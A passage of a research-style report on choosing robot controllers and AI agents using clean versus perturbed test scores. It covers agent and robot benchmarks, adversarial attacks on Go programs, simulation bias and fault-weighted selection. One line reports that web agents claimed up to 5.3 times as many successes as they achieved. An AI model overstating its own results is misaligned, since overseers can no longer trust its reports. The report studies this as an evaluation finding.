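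The study's main conclusion is that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. Reliability here includes robustness, consistency across repeated runs and the ability to predict when an answer is likely to be wrong, so the conclusion isn't about robustness alone. More accurate agents still tend to be more reliable. Across the 15 agents on the study's website, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability, calculated here, is +0.92. The least accurate agent has an accuracy of 17% and a reliability of 0.69, and the most accurate has 80% and 0.85.

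Robustness has a much weaker relation to accuracy. The same scores give a correlation of +0.31, which is not significant with 15 agents. The most robust agent has a robustness of 0.99 but an accuracy of 50%, so it would solve far fewer tasks under perturbation than the most accurate agent, which has a robustness of 0.97.

The results for faults say little about robustness because nearly every agent did well. Eight of the 15 scored 1.00, including the three least accurate. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this ceiling effect, and their published procedure suggests a reason for it. The testing program injects a timeout, a server error or a similar fault into 20% of tool calls. It then makes up to three attempts to recover, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, before it passes the failure on to the agent. The share of calls that fail from the agent's point of view is therefore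 only

$$0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.021,$$

or about 2%. Even then, the agent can often call the tool again. A tool that stays broken for the whole task, like a motor that stays weak, would be a much harder test.

The agents differed more in their robustness to rephrased instructions. A language model rewrote each task the way a hurried person might type it, with abbreviations and typos. Robustness scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.96 and had almost no correlation with accuracy (+0.12). Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost much more on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of valid actions in τ-bench's customer-service tasks. On the open web, a small misreading can lead an agent to an entirely different search.

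Rabanser and colleagues also answer the objection that sufficiently capable models would be reliable anyway. They accept it only in the limit of perfect accuracy, which today's agents are far from reaching on realistic tasks. For robustness, even this seems to concede too much, because perfect accuracy on a clean test doesn't determine performance under perturbation, as the results for robot policies with nearly perfect clean scores showed.

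### Web agents and changed rules

Agents that perform similarly in a clean test can perform differently under harder perturbations. In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) built ten websites with 149 tasks and tested eight models on each task under seven conditions. They scored each agent by the percentage of checkpoints it passed, such as reaching the right page or filling in a form correctly. Human testers passed every checkpoint under every condition, so the perturbed tasks were possible.

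The table shows five of the eight models under the clean condition and four of the six perturbations.

| Condition | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 61.4 | 59.3 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 43.0 |
| Distorted page layout | 54.8 | 53.7 | 49.1 | 41.6 | 38.5 |
| Actions fail at random | 54.0 | 51.3 | 45.5 | 47.7 | 39.7 |
| Double click needed, with a notice | 38.3 | 39.4 | 29.0 | 39.0 | 26.0 |
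| Double click needed, no notice | 33.7 | 28.9 | 23.4 | 28.9 | 24.1 |

Changing the rules lowered scores far more than making actions unreliable. When 35% of actions failed at random, the eight models' average score fell from 54 to 46. When some buttons needed a double click instead of a single one, the average fell to 31 if the page displayed a notice and to 26 if it didn't. An agent can overcome a random failure by trying again, but repeating a single click never works on a button that needs a double click.

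GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were half a point apart in the clean test. With the distorted layout, GPT-5.2 was 7.5 points ahead, and Claude Opus 4.5 ranked sixth of the eight models. With the double-click notice, Claude Opus 4.5 was 10 points ahead and ranked second. These differences could help a buyer who knew which kind of change to expect, but they can't be inferred from the clean scores.

The perturbations changed the clean-test ranking less at the top. The best model in the clean test, o4-mini, also scored highest under five of the six perturbations and was about one point behind the leader under the sixth. Across all eight models, the rank correlation between the clean score and the average perturbed score is +0.90, as calculated for this report. The weakest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, lost the fewest points on average, 8, compared with 13 for o4-mini.

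The agents also judged their own success poorly. Bai and colleagues found that when the click rules changed, agents reported up to 5.3 times as many successes as they achieved.

### Phone agents

*AndroidReality* tests eight openly available agents that operate a phone by looking at its screen. It takes 116 tasks from an existing benchmark and pairs each with one of 24 perturbations, such as larger text, a lost tap or a notification. Liu and colleagues report that the agents lost between 13 and 36 percentage points.

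Both ends of that range should be interpreted cautiously. GUI-Owl-1.5-4B had the 13-point loss, falling from 43% to 30%. When pop-ups and other interruptions appeared, it lost only 2 points, from 32% to 30%, but Liu and colleagues warn that an agent that scores so low without interruptions has few points to lose.

UI-TARS-1.5-7B lost 36 points, but its clean score comes from its developers' paper rather than from the same test as its perturbed score, so some of the loss could reflect a different set-up. An older agent from the same developers, whose clean score also comes from that paper, lost only about 7 points, judging by its results in each category, which is outside the stated range. The six agents with clean and perturbed scores from the same test lost between 13 and 25 points, and the rank correlation between their clean and perturbed scores is +0.77.

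The highest-scoring agent differed between the clean and perturbed tests. GUI-Owl-1.5-32B led the clean test with 68%, ahead of GUI-Owl-7B with 64%. With perturbations, the smaller and older GUI-Owl-7B led by 48% to 43%. That lead amounts to six tasks, and each agent attempted each task only once, so it could be luck.

As on the web, lost or delayed actions did comparatively little harm, because agents tend to repeat an action when the screen doesn't change. The same habit hurt them when the layout changed. An agent would tap where a button used to be, see no effect, and tap there again, sometimes dozens of times.

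Liu and colleagues then added a checking step to GUI-Owl-7B without retraining it. Before each action, the underlying model looks for four problems: a repeated failure, an action that had no effect, an interruption, and a screen unrelated to the task. If it finds one, it tries to recover before continuing. With this step, failed tasks fell from 60 to 50 in the perturbed test and from 44 to 35 in the clean test. Both scores therefore rose, which is one way better agents can end up with higher perturbed scores. But the gap between the tests hardly changed, from 16 tasks to 15, so the perturbations caused about as many extra failures as before.

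### Superhuman Go programs

Agents with clean scores of 50% or 60% have room to improve, whereas in the board game Go, average performance was already far above human level. An opponent is part of a Go program's environment, so an opponent that plays in an unusual way is a perturbation, even though the goal is still to win the game.

KataGo is a leading open-source Go program. In 2022, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reported on programs trained specifically to beat it, which won by exploiting blind spots without playing Go well in general. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, one of them won all 1,000 games it played against KataGo with KataGo's look-ahead search turned off. Without search, KataGo is about as strong as a top-100 European professional. The same weakness affected several other superhuman programs, including ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero.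 People had practised against KataGo and used it to analyse games for years, apparently without anyone exploiting this weakness.

Tseng et al. (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, point out that Go has no fundamental trade-off between ordinary and worst-case performance. A perfect player would be safe against every opponent, so this weakness must come from the gap between the trained programs and perfect play. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research, suggests that the weakness arises because programs such as KataGo learn by playing against themselves, and the positions that the attack relies on are rare in those games. Li and colleagues similarly argue that a policy can have a tiny average error and still be wrong in situations an adversary can steer it into.

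Tseng et al. tried three defences. They trained KataGo on positions from the known attack, trained it against a series of new attackers, and built a program with a different kind of neural network. Some defences stopped the attacks they were designed for, but none withstood new attackers trained against the defended program. For example, an attacker trained with roughly a quarter of the computing power used for the second defence won about 90% of games against it.

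Go programs play better when they examine more possible continuations before each move, and this extra search also made KataGo more robust to attack. KataGo's developers had trained its December 2023 version on positions from the earlier attack. *Beyond the Board* (2024) reports that a new attacker beat this version in 65% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 continuations per move and in 27% when it examined 65,536. But KataGo is superhuman with far less search than that, and a program of its strength should almost never lose to such an opponent.

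These experiments show that a program with a very high average score can still have a weakness that ordinary opponents almost never expose. Attempts to remove the weakness have not succeeded. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (Shih et al., December 2025) still described KataGo as a state-of-the-art program that researchers had found ways to exploit. The experiments can't show whether stronger Go programs are generally more robust than weaker ones, because each attacker trained against a particular program.

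## Experiments that choose a controller by its unperturbed score

A correlation across a group of controllers doesn't directly show how well the unperturbed score works for choosing one of them. To test this, researchers can select a controller by its unperturbed score and then run it under perturbation. Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026) compared this selection rule with seven others on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, in *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*.

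### A trial with a walking robot

They took a policy that could already walk and trained it further, with a penalty on changes between successive motor commands. They used four penalty weights, including zero, and saved four checkpoints for each, which gave 16 candidates. They repeated the training with four random seeds. They then tested each candidate in three unperturbed episodes. Most selection rules considered only candidates that completed at least two of these episodes and had an average reward of at least 90% of the highest.

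Each rule picked one policy per seed, and the researchers ran it with motors that responded late and noisily. If the policy's command at step $t$ is $u_t$, the motors received

$$v_t = (1-\alpha)\,u_t + \alpha\,v_{t-1} + \epsilon_t.$$

The lag weight $\alpha$ was 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2. The noise $\epsilon_t$ had a standard deviation of 0 or 0.02, for commands that range from −1 to 1. There were five episodes in each of the six conditions, and 120 perturbed episodes in total for each rule. The perturbations were mild. Even the largest lag weight delays slow movements by only a quarter of a simulation step.

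| Rule | Mean reward per step | Episodes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Best choice if perturbed results are known | 4.671 | 100% |
| Lowest spectral entropy of the commands | 4.480 | 97.5% |
| Commands that repeat most exactly | 4.398 | 95.0% |
| Random eligible policy | 4.286 | 90.9% |
| Highest unperturbed reward | 4.005 | 80.0% |
| Smoothest commands | 2.999 | 47.5% |

Choosing the policy with the highest unperturbed reward gave a worse result than choosing at random among the good policies. Steps after a fall earned no reward, so falls alone could explain the lower reward.

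Spectral entropy measures how widely a signal's power spreads over different frequencies. If $p_i$ is the share of the power at frequency $i$ and there are $n$ frequencies, the entropy, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \ln p_i.$$

A pure sine wave has an entropy of 0, and a signal with equal power at all frequencies has 1. With 1,024 possible frequencies, a signal made of two equally strong tones has an entropy of 0.1. Karlov and Kravatskiy applied the measure to the overall size of the robot's six motor commands. A steady, repetitive gait has a low entropy, and they expected policies with regular commands to cope better with lag and noise.

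### Why the top scorer and the smoothest policy fell

The paper doesn't explain the top scorer's falls. Luck in the three clean episodes can't be the whole reason, because a policy that was merely lucky should have done about as well as a random eligible one, and the top scorer did worse. The reason may be that Walker2d's reward favours fast walking, which leaves less time to correct a late step. The highest reward would then go to policies with little margin, as it does on Doyle's plant.

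The falls in the perturbed trial could also be due to chance. The rule made only four choices, and each policy walked for 30 perturbed episodes, so one bad choice could account for all 24 falls. That policy might even have fallen without perturbation, because three clean episodes are a weak test. A policy that falls in 20% of clean episodes still has a 51% chance of completing three in a row.

The smoothness rule picked the policy whose commands changed least from step to step, and the policies it chose fell in 63 of 120 episodes. A related rule, which divided the changes in the commands' overall size by their variance, did almost as badly, so small commands can't be the only problem. A more likely explanation is that the smoothest candidates had trained with the heaviest penalty on changing their commands. Such a policy may walk well when undisturbed but correct a stumble too slowly.

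Smoothness also differs from regularity, because a brisk gait that repeats exactly has regular commands that change quickly, and a slow gait can have smooth commands without being regular. In an unperturbed run, smoothness mostly reflects how a policy moves when it has little to correct.

Spectral entropy's success is less certain than the table suggests, because it was the best of eight rules on one simulated robot with one family of motor faults. Karlov and Kravatskiy were mainly testing a different measure, an estimate of how many independent cycles the commands contain. Controllers chosen by that measure earned 4.313 and completed 90.8% of episodes, about the same as controllers chosen at random. In another experiment, where they chose among image-recognition networks, their measure did better than spectral entropy. Its choices were on average 0.41 percentage points less accurate than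 the best network, compared with 1.00 points for spectral entropy. The robot trial is therefore better evidence that controllers with good clean scores can differ greatly under motor faults than that controllers should be chosen by spectral entropy.

### Why the highest score is usually too high

Suppose 16 controllers are equally good, and each score has a standard error of 0.2 from luck. The highest score will on average be about 0.35 above the true value, because the maximum of 16 normally distributed errors is on average about 1.77 standard errors above zero. With 1,000 controllers, the average excess is about 0.65. The same regression to the mean makes a top scorer seem to lose more under a fault.

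More test episodes reduce this error, but they can't remove an advantage that the controller has in every episode of the clean test and nowhere else. For example, a simulator might model the floor with slightly too much grip, and a controller might use that grip to turn sharply. It would score well over any number of simulated episodes but slip on a real floor.

Training a controller makes this problem worse than choosing one from a shortlist does. The optimiser in effect compares a huge number of controllers, and it moves towards any that score higher because of the simulator's errors.

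### Simulation optimisation bias

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the resulting overestimate the simulation optimisation bias. Let $\xi$ stand for the physical properties of a simulator, such as masses, friction and delays, and let $J(\theta,\xi)$ be the expected return of the controller with parameters $\theta$ there. The designer wants a high average over all the conditions that may occur, $J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_\xi[J(\theta,\xi)]$, but can train on only $n$ sampled simulators. Training therefore maximises

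$$\hat J_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\theta,\xi_i).$$

The bias is the expected winning score minus the best achievable average:

$$b_n = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\max_\theta \hat J_n(\theta)\right] - \max_\theta J(\theta) \ \ge\ 0.$$

For any sample of simulators, the winning score is at least as high as the score of any particular controller $\theta$. Averaging over all possible samples gives $\mathbb{E}[\max_\theta \hat J_n(\theta)] \ge J(\theta)$. This holds for every controller, including the one with the best true average, so the bias can't be negative.

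An invented example shows how large it can be. The delivery company trains its robot in simulation, on pavement that may be dry or wet. Dry and wet pavement are equally common in service, and training can produce one of three controllers.

| Controller | Dry pavement | Wet pavement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 95 | 45 | 70 |
| Cautious | 50 | 90 | 70 |
| Balanced | 80 | 78 | 79 |

Suppose the company trains with one simulator, drawn at random. If the simulated pavement is dry, the fast controller wins with 95, and if it is wet, the cautious one wins with 90. The winning score averages 92.5, but no controller can average more than 79 in service, so the bias is 13.5 points. The chosen controller averages 70 in service, so the total disappointment is 22.5 points. The other 9 points are the optimality gap, the difference between the best controller's average and the chosen controller's.

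If the company draws two simulators independently, it gets one of each kind half the time and then chooses the balanced controller. The expected winning score falls to 85.75 and the bias to 6.75 points. Muratore and colleagues prove that the expected bias never grows as the number of simulators increases.

The winner can still be the best choice when the bias is positive. If the fast controller scored 85 on wet pavement, it would have the best average, but its dry-pavement score would still overstate how well it does in service. The inequality assumes that the real conditions come from the same distribution as the simulators. A controller could beat its simulated score on a real robot that is easier to control than the simulated ones.

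### Testing whether a controller will transfer

The optimality gap is impossible to calculate exactly for a real robot because nobody knows the best controller. Muratore and colleagues estimate it during training:

1. They sample a set of simulators and train a candidate controller on them.
2. They sample several new sets. Starting from the candidate each time, they train a reference controller on each set.
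3. They compare the candidate with each reference in the simulators where the reference trained, using the same starting positions and sensor noise for both. If the references do much better, the candidate depended too heavily on its own simulators.
4. Training sometimes produces a reference that is worse than the candidate. They then try the other references in that simulator, and count the gap as zero if none does better.
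5. They resample the measured gaps to calculate an upper confidence limit on the average gap. If the limit is above a chosen threshold, they start again with more simulators.

The method deliberately favours the references by testing them in conditions they were trained on. It therefore overestimates the gap on average, which is safer than underestimating it. The method also requires extra computation. If each of ten references is trained on as many simulators as the candidate, only one eleventh of the training simulators are used to train the controller that is deployed.

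Muratore and colleagues tested the method on two real machines, one that tilts a plate to keep a ball at its centre and one that moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Policies trained on a single model with the manufacturer's values solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed in all but two trials with the ball and in every trial with the pole. Policies trained on varied simulators succeeded in most cases.

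This is strong evidence against choosing by the score in one simulator. It doesn't isolate the benefit of estimating the gap, because the comparison included another method that trained on varied simulators and usually transferred. The confidence limit also covers only conditions like those in the sampled simulators, so if every simulated motor is healthy, the limit doesn't cover a weak one.

### Models that tie in the clean test

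Even an accurate clean test may not separate robust models from fragile ones. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data from the training conditions. These models can behave very differently under other conditions.

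One of their examples is a standard epidemic model. In the early weeks, infections grow at a rate of about $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate per day and $D$ is how many days a person stays infectious. Early case counts can be used to estimate this growth rate, but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. A disease with $\beta=0.3$ and $D=10$ and one with $\beta=0.45$ and $D=4$ both grow at 0.2 per day, so they fit the early data equally well. But about 30% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic, and about 12% at the peak of the second.

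The same thing happens in neural networks that differ only in the random seed. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50. On ordinary test images, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary images had no statistically detectable correlation with accuracy on any of the corrupted sets they examined.

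Choosing the classifier with the best ordinary score of the 50 would thus have been close to choosing at random for accuracy on pixelated images. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, testing on pixelated images could have found a classifier about 5 points better on them than average, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. Pixelation was an extreme case, though, and for changes in brightness the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. Accuracy on one kind of corruption also poorly predicted accuracy on another, so the buyer would have to test the kind that matters.

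D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a direct conflict between the clean score and robustness. In a conflict, the best clean score requires a shortcut, such as diagnosing skin cancer partly from the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious lesions. Every model trained for the highest clean score should then have the same weakness, and removing it lowers clean accuracy. Under underspecification, some of the top-scoring models may already be robust, and the difficulty is finding them.

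Controllers with similar unperturbed performance can also differ widely in robustness. Venkataraman and Seiler's controllers for a flexible aircraft had similar objective values but very different stability margins, and the five policies with the best clean scores in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* scored very differently under perturbation. Those five policies also differ in design and training data, so random seeds alone can't explain the gap.

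### Choosing without running the robot

Some teams that train a policy on recorded demonstrations often choose the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, rather than the highest clean success rate. Validation loss measures how far the policy's predicted actions are from those in held-out recordings. *RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) tested this rule with 1,800 runs on a real robot arm. Validation loss ranked the checkpoints of a policy trained to do three tabletop tasks in roughly the reverse of their true order. The ranking was better for π0.5, which had much more prior training.

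They also showed why average prediction error can mislead. To a policy that puts a lid on a box, they added either small errors throughout the task or larger errors only while the robot aligned the lid. The average prediction error changed by about 2.5% in both cases, but success fell by 4 percentage points with the small errors and by 40 with the larger ones.

The RACE score allows for this. It doesn't count deviations no larger than the differences between successful recordings in similar situations. After a large deviation, it gives less weight to the rest of the recording, because a real robot would probably no longer be following it. In simulation, with held-out demonstrations, the score's average rank correlation with the true success rate was 0.83, compared with 0.52 for validation loss. But those success rates were measured in unperturbed runs, so a checkpoint chosen this way should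 do well in the unperturbed task and may still fail when perturbed.

### When simulated rankings carry over to real robots

Simulated tests can rank real robot policies well if they simulate the conditions of interest. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, used a video-generating model in place of a conventional physics simulator. The model receives the policy's planned movements and the images from the robot's four cameras, then generates the images that should follow. The policy reacts to these images, and the process repeats for eight seconds.

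The team compared the generated outcomes with more than 1,600 runs on real two-armed robots. For eight policies in ordinary scenes, the predicted success rates were lower than the real ones but correlated strongly with them and ranked the policies accurately. The team then used an image-editing program to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle, and built matching scenes in the real world.

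For the policy that did best in ordinary scenes, predicted and real success correlated at 0.86 across the types of change. The simulator correctly predicted that toys would reduce success the least and unfamiliar objects the most. It also ranked five policies well under most of the changes, but not with unfamiliar objects, where all the policies did so badly that there was little difference to predict.

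Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, report an even closer match. Six policies each attempted the same 90 tasks on real robots, and the success rates predicted in simulation had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones. The mean maximum rank violation was 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points. To calculate it, they took each policy's largest real difference in success rate from any policy that the simulator ranked in the wrong order relative to it, then averaged these differences. Any ranking mistakes therefore involved policies that were almost equally good.

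Their test was easier in that the video model received the policy's sequence of actions for the whole session, so the policy didn't have to react to generated images. The result shows that the model can predict whether a given series of movements will succeed, but it is weaker evidence that the model could predict how a policy would respond to a new fault.

Most robot recordings show successes, and Tu and colleagues also found that earlier video models predicted failed runs less accurately than successful ones. Any simulated test of robustness that used such a model could make a fragile policy look safe. They therefore trained their own model further on deliberately altered actions, such as a gripper that closes at the wrong moment, and rewarded it for physically plausible results.

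In all these comparisons, each simulated test used the same conditions as its real counterpart. A high correlation therefore means that a simulated test with a cloth on the table can stand in for the same test on a real robot, not that success on a bare table predicts success with the cloth. The Gemini team had to simulate each changed scene to learn how the policies would do there.

The policies in the Gemini study had also learned from recordings of real robots, so they could not have learned to exploit the video model's mistakes. If developers trained policies inside such a model, or repeatedly picked the highest scorer from thousands of candidates, the simulation optimisation bias would return. They would then need a separate test, preferably on a real robot, to check the chosen policy's score.

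These video models have mainly been shown to work for visual changes and tabletop handling. For a weak motor or a delayed command, a conventional physics simulator is the more obvious tool, and it can take little computing time. In the Walker2d trial, the unperturbed episodes took 5.5 seconds of computing per policy and the perturbed ones took 44.7 seconds. At that rate, Karlov and Kravatskiy could test all 16 candidates from one seed under lag and noise in about 12 minutes.

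## Weighing normal and faulty operation when choosing a controller

Tests can show that one controller is better in normal operation and another is better when something goes wrong. Which one to install then depends on how often things go wrong.

Suppose a share $p$ of episodes involves a perturbation. A controller with unperturbed score $x$ and perturbed score $y$ has an average score of $(1-p)x + py$. Let controller 1 be better without perturbation and controller 2 better with it. Their averages are equal when

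$$(1-p)(x_1-x_2) = p\,(y_2-y_1).$$

Solving for $p$ gives the break-even perturbation rate:

$$p^* = \frac{x_1-x_2}{(x_1-x_2)+(y_2-y_1)}.$$

Controller 1 has the higher average when the fault rate is below $p^*$, and controller 2 does when it is above. In the delivery-robot example, A leads by 5 points on a healthy robot and trails by 7 with a weak knee, so $p^*$ is 5/12, or 42%. The company should install A unless it expects a weak knee in more than 42% of runs.

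### Break-even rates for published pairs

The break-even rates in this table are new calculations from the scores in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (first two rows), Chen and colleagues (third row) and Li and colleagues (last two rows, for the simulated HalfCheetah robot).

| Better unperturbed | Better perturbed | Perturbation | Lead unperturbed | Deficit perturbed | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
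| FastWAM | π0.5 | Runtime | 4.5 | 3.7 | 55% |
| FastWAM | π0.5 | Static | 4.5 | 10.8 | 29% |
| AVA-VLA | CogACT | Average of 22 kinds | 1.0 | 8.7 | 10% |
| Standard training | Adversarial training | Worst attack | 3,636 | 1,292 | 74% |
| Standard training | BARPO | Worst attack | 211 | 3,394 | 6% |

A controller that performs better in normal operation can still be the right choice even if it does worse under perturbation. π0.5 beats FastWAM under runtime perturbations, but FastWAM is still the better choice if those perturbations affect fewer than half of all episodes. For HalfCheetah, ordinary adversarial training is better than standard training only if the worst attack occurs in at least about three quarters of episodes. If the perturbation is random noise, the standard controller is always the better choice, because it performs better both with and without the noise.

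A small lead in unperturbed performance, however, is easily outweighed by greater robustness. BARPO loses so little performance in normal operation that it is the better choice if more than 6% of episodes are under attack. GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA both scored 95% in Chen and colleagues' clean test, but GR00T-N1.7 scored 7.7 points higher under perturbation, so it is the better choice if there is any chance of those perturbations.

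Small leads are also uncertain. AVA-VLA's one-point lead over CogACT is based on 200 clean episodes per controller. If the runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval for that lead is about −3.5 to +5.5 points, so the break-even rate could be from zero to 39%.

The company often needs only a rough estimate of $p$. For FastWAM and π0.5 under runtime perturbations, a change of 10 percentage points in $p$ shifts the difference between their averages by only 0.8 points. So if the true rate is close to break-even, a wrong choice caused by an error in $p$ lowers the average only slightly.

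### When some failures cost more than others

A high cost of failure does not by itself favour the more robust controller. If a success earns $g$ and a failure costs $c$, a controller with an average success rate $s$ earns

$$sg - (1-s)c = s(g+c) - c.$$

This rises with $s$ however large $c$ is, so the controller that succeeds more often on average remains the better choice. A high cost can still affect whether either controller is worth using. If a failure costs 19 times what a success earns, a controller loses money if it succeeds less than 95% of the time.

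The break-even rate changes when failures under perturbation cost more than ordinary ones. A healthy delivery robot that fails might stop and wait for help, while one with a weak knee might fall into the road. Let $c_0$ be the cost of an ordinary failure and $c_1$ the cost of a failure under perturbation. Then

$$p^* = \frac{x_1-x_2}{(x_1-x_2)+w\,(y_2-y_1)}, \qquad w = \frac{g+c_1}{g+c_0}.$$

If a success scores 1, an ordinary failure scores −1 and a failure under perturbation scores −19, then $w$ is 10. The break-even rate between FastWAM and π0.5 under runtime perturbations then falls from 55% to 11%.

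A success rate also doesn't measure how severe each failure is, so a stalled arm counts the same as a broken window. For a similar reason, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a separate, hard constraint. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still have a good average.

### When an adversary picks the moment

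The formula assumes that perturbations occur at random, but an attacker can wait for the episodes where they do the most damage. Suppose an attacker can perturb only a limited share of episodes but knows which ones would succeed without the perturbation and fail with it. Each attack then reduces the number of successes by one until no vulnerable episodes remain.

If the attacker targets 10% of episodes, FastWAM loses 10 points instead of the 2.8 it would lose to random runtime perturbations. π0.5 also loses 10 points, so its greater robustness gives it no advantage at first. It stops losing points at 73.8, its score with every episode perturbed, and FastWAM falls to that level when the attacker reaches 24% of episodes. The break-even rate is therefore 24%, compared with 55% for random perturbations. (This assumes that a perturbation never turns a failure into a success.)

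If an attacker can perturb every episode and choose the type of perturbation, the average is irrelevant and only the controller's lowest score under any available perturbation matters.

### When nobody knows which faults will occur

A company that does not know which faults to expect could choose the policy with the highest worst-case score or the one with the smallest maximum regret. Regret under a given fault is the best score any available policy achieves minus the chosen policy's score. The table applies both rules to the six categories of static perturbation in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*.

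| Category | MolmoAct2 | X-VLA | LingBot-VA | Best of 17 policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object positions and layout | 63.8 | 42.1 | 52.2 | 63.8 |
| Scene and object appearance | 85.0 | 81.7 | 86.1 | 89.3 |
| Cameras and image quality | 65.1 | 49.3 | 35.7 | 70.8 |
| Timing of commands | 0.0 | 71.7 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| Robot posture and calibration | 85.0 | 61.7 | 98.3 | 98.3 |
| Wording of instructions | 94.6 | 90.8 | 97.1 | 97.1 |
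| **Lowest score** | 0.0 | 42.1 | 35.7 | |
| **Largest regret** | 86.7 | 36.6 | 35.1 | |

MolmoAct2 has the best average of the 17 policies, X-VLA has the best worst case, and LingBot-VA narrowly has the smallest maximum regret. If the company can rule out lasting timing faults, MolmoAct2 is best by all three rules. Measuring the delay on the robot's network connection would therefore help more than debating which rule to use.

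Both rules depend on how the benchmark groups faults. LingBot-VA's success rate averages 35.7% across camera and image-quality faults, but is only 6% with shifted cameras. A company that expects shifted cameras should treat them as a separate category.

### Screening first, then testing under faults

Perturbed tests are expensive, so a company can first discard controllers whose unperturbed scores are too low. The break-even condition gives a cutoff. A controller that trails by $x_1-x_2$ in the unperturbed task can still have the better average if

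$$x_1-x_2 < \frac{p}{1-p}\,(y_2-y_1).$$

If the company expects perturbations in 20% of episodes and perturbed scores that differ by at most 15 points, a controller whose clean score is more than 3.75 points below the best can't match that controller's average across all episodes. The company should set the minimum clean score slightly lower than this to allow for noise.

In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, a cutoff four points below the highest clean score would keep six of the 17 policies. These six include the best policy under static perturbations and the best under runtime perturbations.

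The company then tests the remaining controllers under the faults it expects, at several strengths. Chen and colleagues found that π0.5 and another policy, TBD-VLA, both kept about two thirds of their unperturbed success with mild motion blur. With strong blur, TBD-VLA still kept about 68%, but π0.5 kept only 0.5%. TBD-VLA, however, kept only 0.5% of its success under the most severe loss of information about the robot's own joints and hand, while the increase in severity had almost no effect on π0.5.

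Faults that are likely to occur together should be tested together. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, π0.5 succeeded in 77% of episodes when the target location for an object moved, and in 65% when the robot dropped the object. It succeeded in 23% of episodes with both problems, compared with the roughly 54% expected if each problem independently removed its usual share of successes.

The number of episodes depends on how small a difference matters. Telling a 70% success rate from 74% requires, for each controller,

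$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.70\times0.30+0.74\times0.26)}{0.04^2} \approx 1{,}970$$

episodes. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. At one minute per episode, testing two controllers would take about 66 hours. Telling 70% from 85% takes only about 120 episodes each.

Comparing two controllers takes fewer episodes when both are given the same starting positions and faults. If their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, about half as many episodes are enough. But extra episodes on the same few tasks are a poor substitute for more tasks, because they show little about how the controllers would do on other tasks.

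A company that only needs to choose one of the two can also accept less certainty. With 200 independent episodes each, the controller with the true rate of 74% will score higher about 81% of the time. If the company chooses the wrong one, it loses 4 percentage points, and only in perturbed episodes. It should test the winner again on new episodes, because the highest score in any comparison is partly luck.

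### Fault testing in safety standards

Safety-critical industries don't let good normal performance compensate for failure under a fault. According to Rabanser and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires tests of aircraft sensors at extreme temperatures and under turbulence and vibration. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets mandatory response times for digital computers in reactors. Controllers could similarly be required to reach a minimum score under each expected fault. The company would then choose the controller with the best average score from those that pass.

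Rabanser and colleagues recommend that AI agents meet minimum thresholds before moving from a pilot to full use, with stricter requirements for agents that act without human review. In their example, a 90% success rate with unpredictable failures may be good enough for an assistant whose work a person checks, but not for a system that acts alone. By the same reasoning, a robot arm that works alone should meet stricter requirements than one with an operator beside it.

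Testing alone can't establish the lowest failure rates these industries require. The aviation target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. If a system runs for $n$ hours without such an error, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about $3/n$ per hour. Showing that a system meets the target would take about 3 billion error-free hours, or 340,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft, so engineers also have to analyse how the system can fail. Rabanser and colleagues note that nuclear regulators model thousands of potential failure modes.

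Standards for learned controllers are still being developed. *GURU* (2026), which proposes a system for automating critical engineering work, describes one that the aviation bodies SAE and EUROCAE are developing jointly. That standard would place learned components within a development process that includes independent verification.

### Adding a monitor and a fallback

A company can combine a capable controller with a simpler one for emergencies, rather than use one controller in all conditions. In the Simplex architecture, a monitor determines when to switch between them. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that the emergency controller typically stops the machine or carries out safe operations with classical control methods. Engineers must design the switching rule separately for each system.

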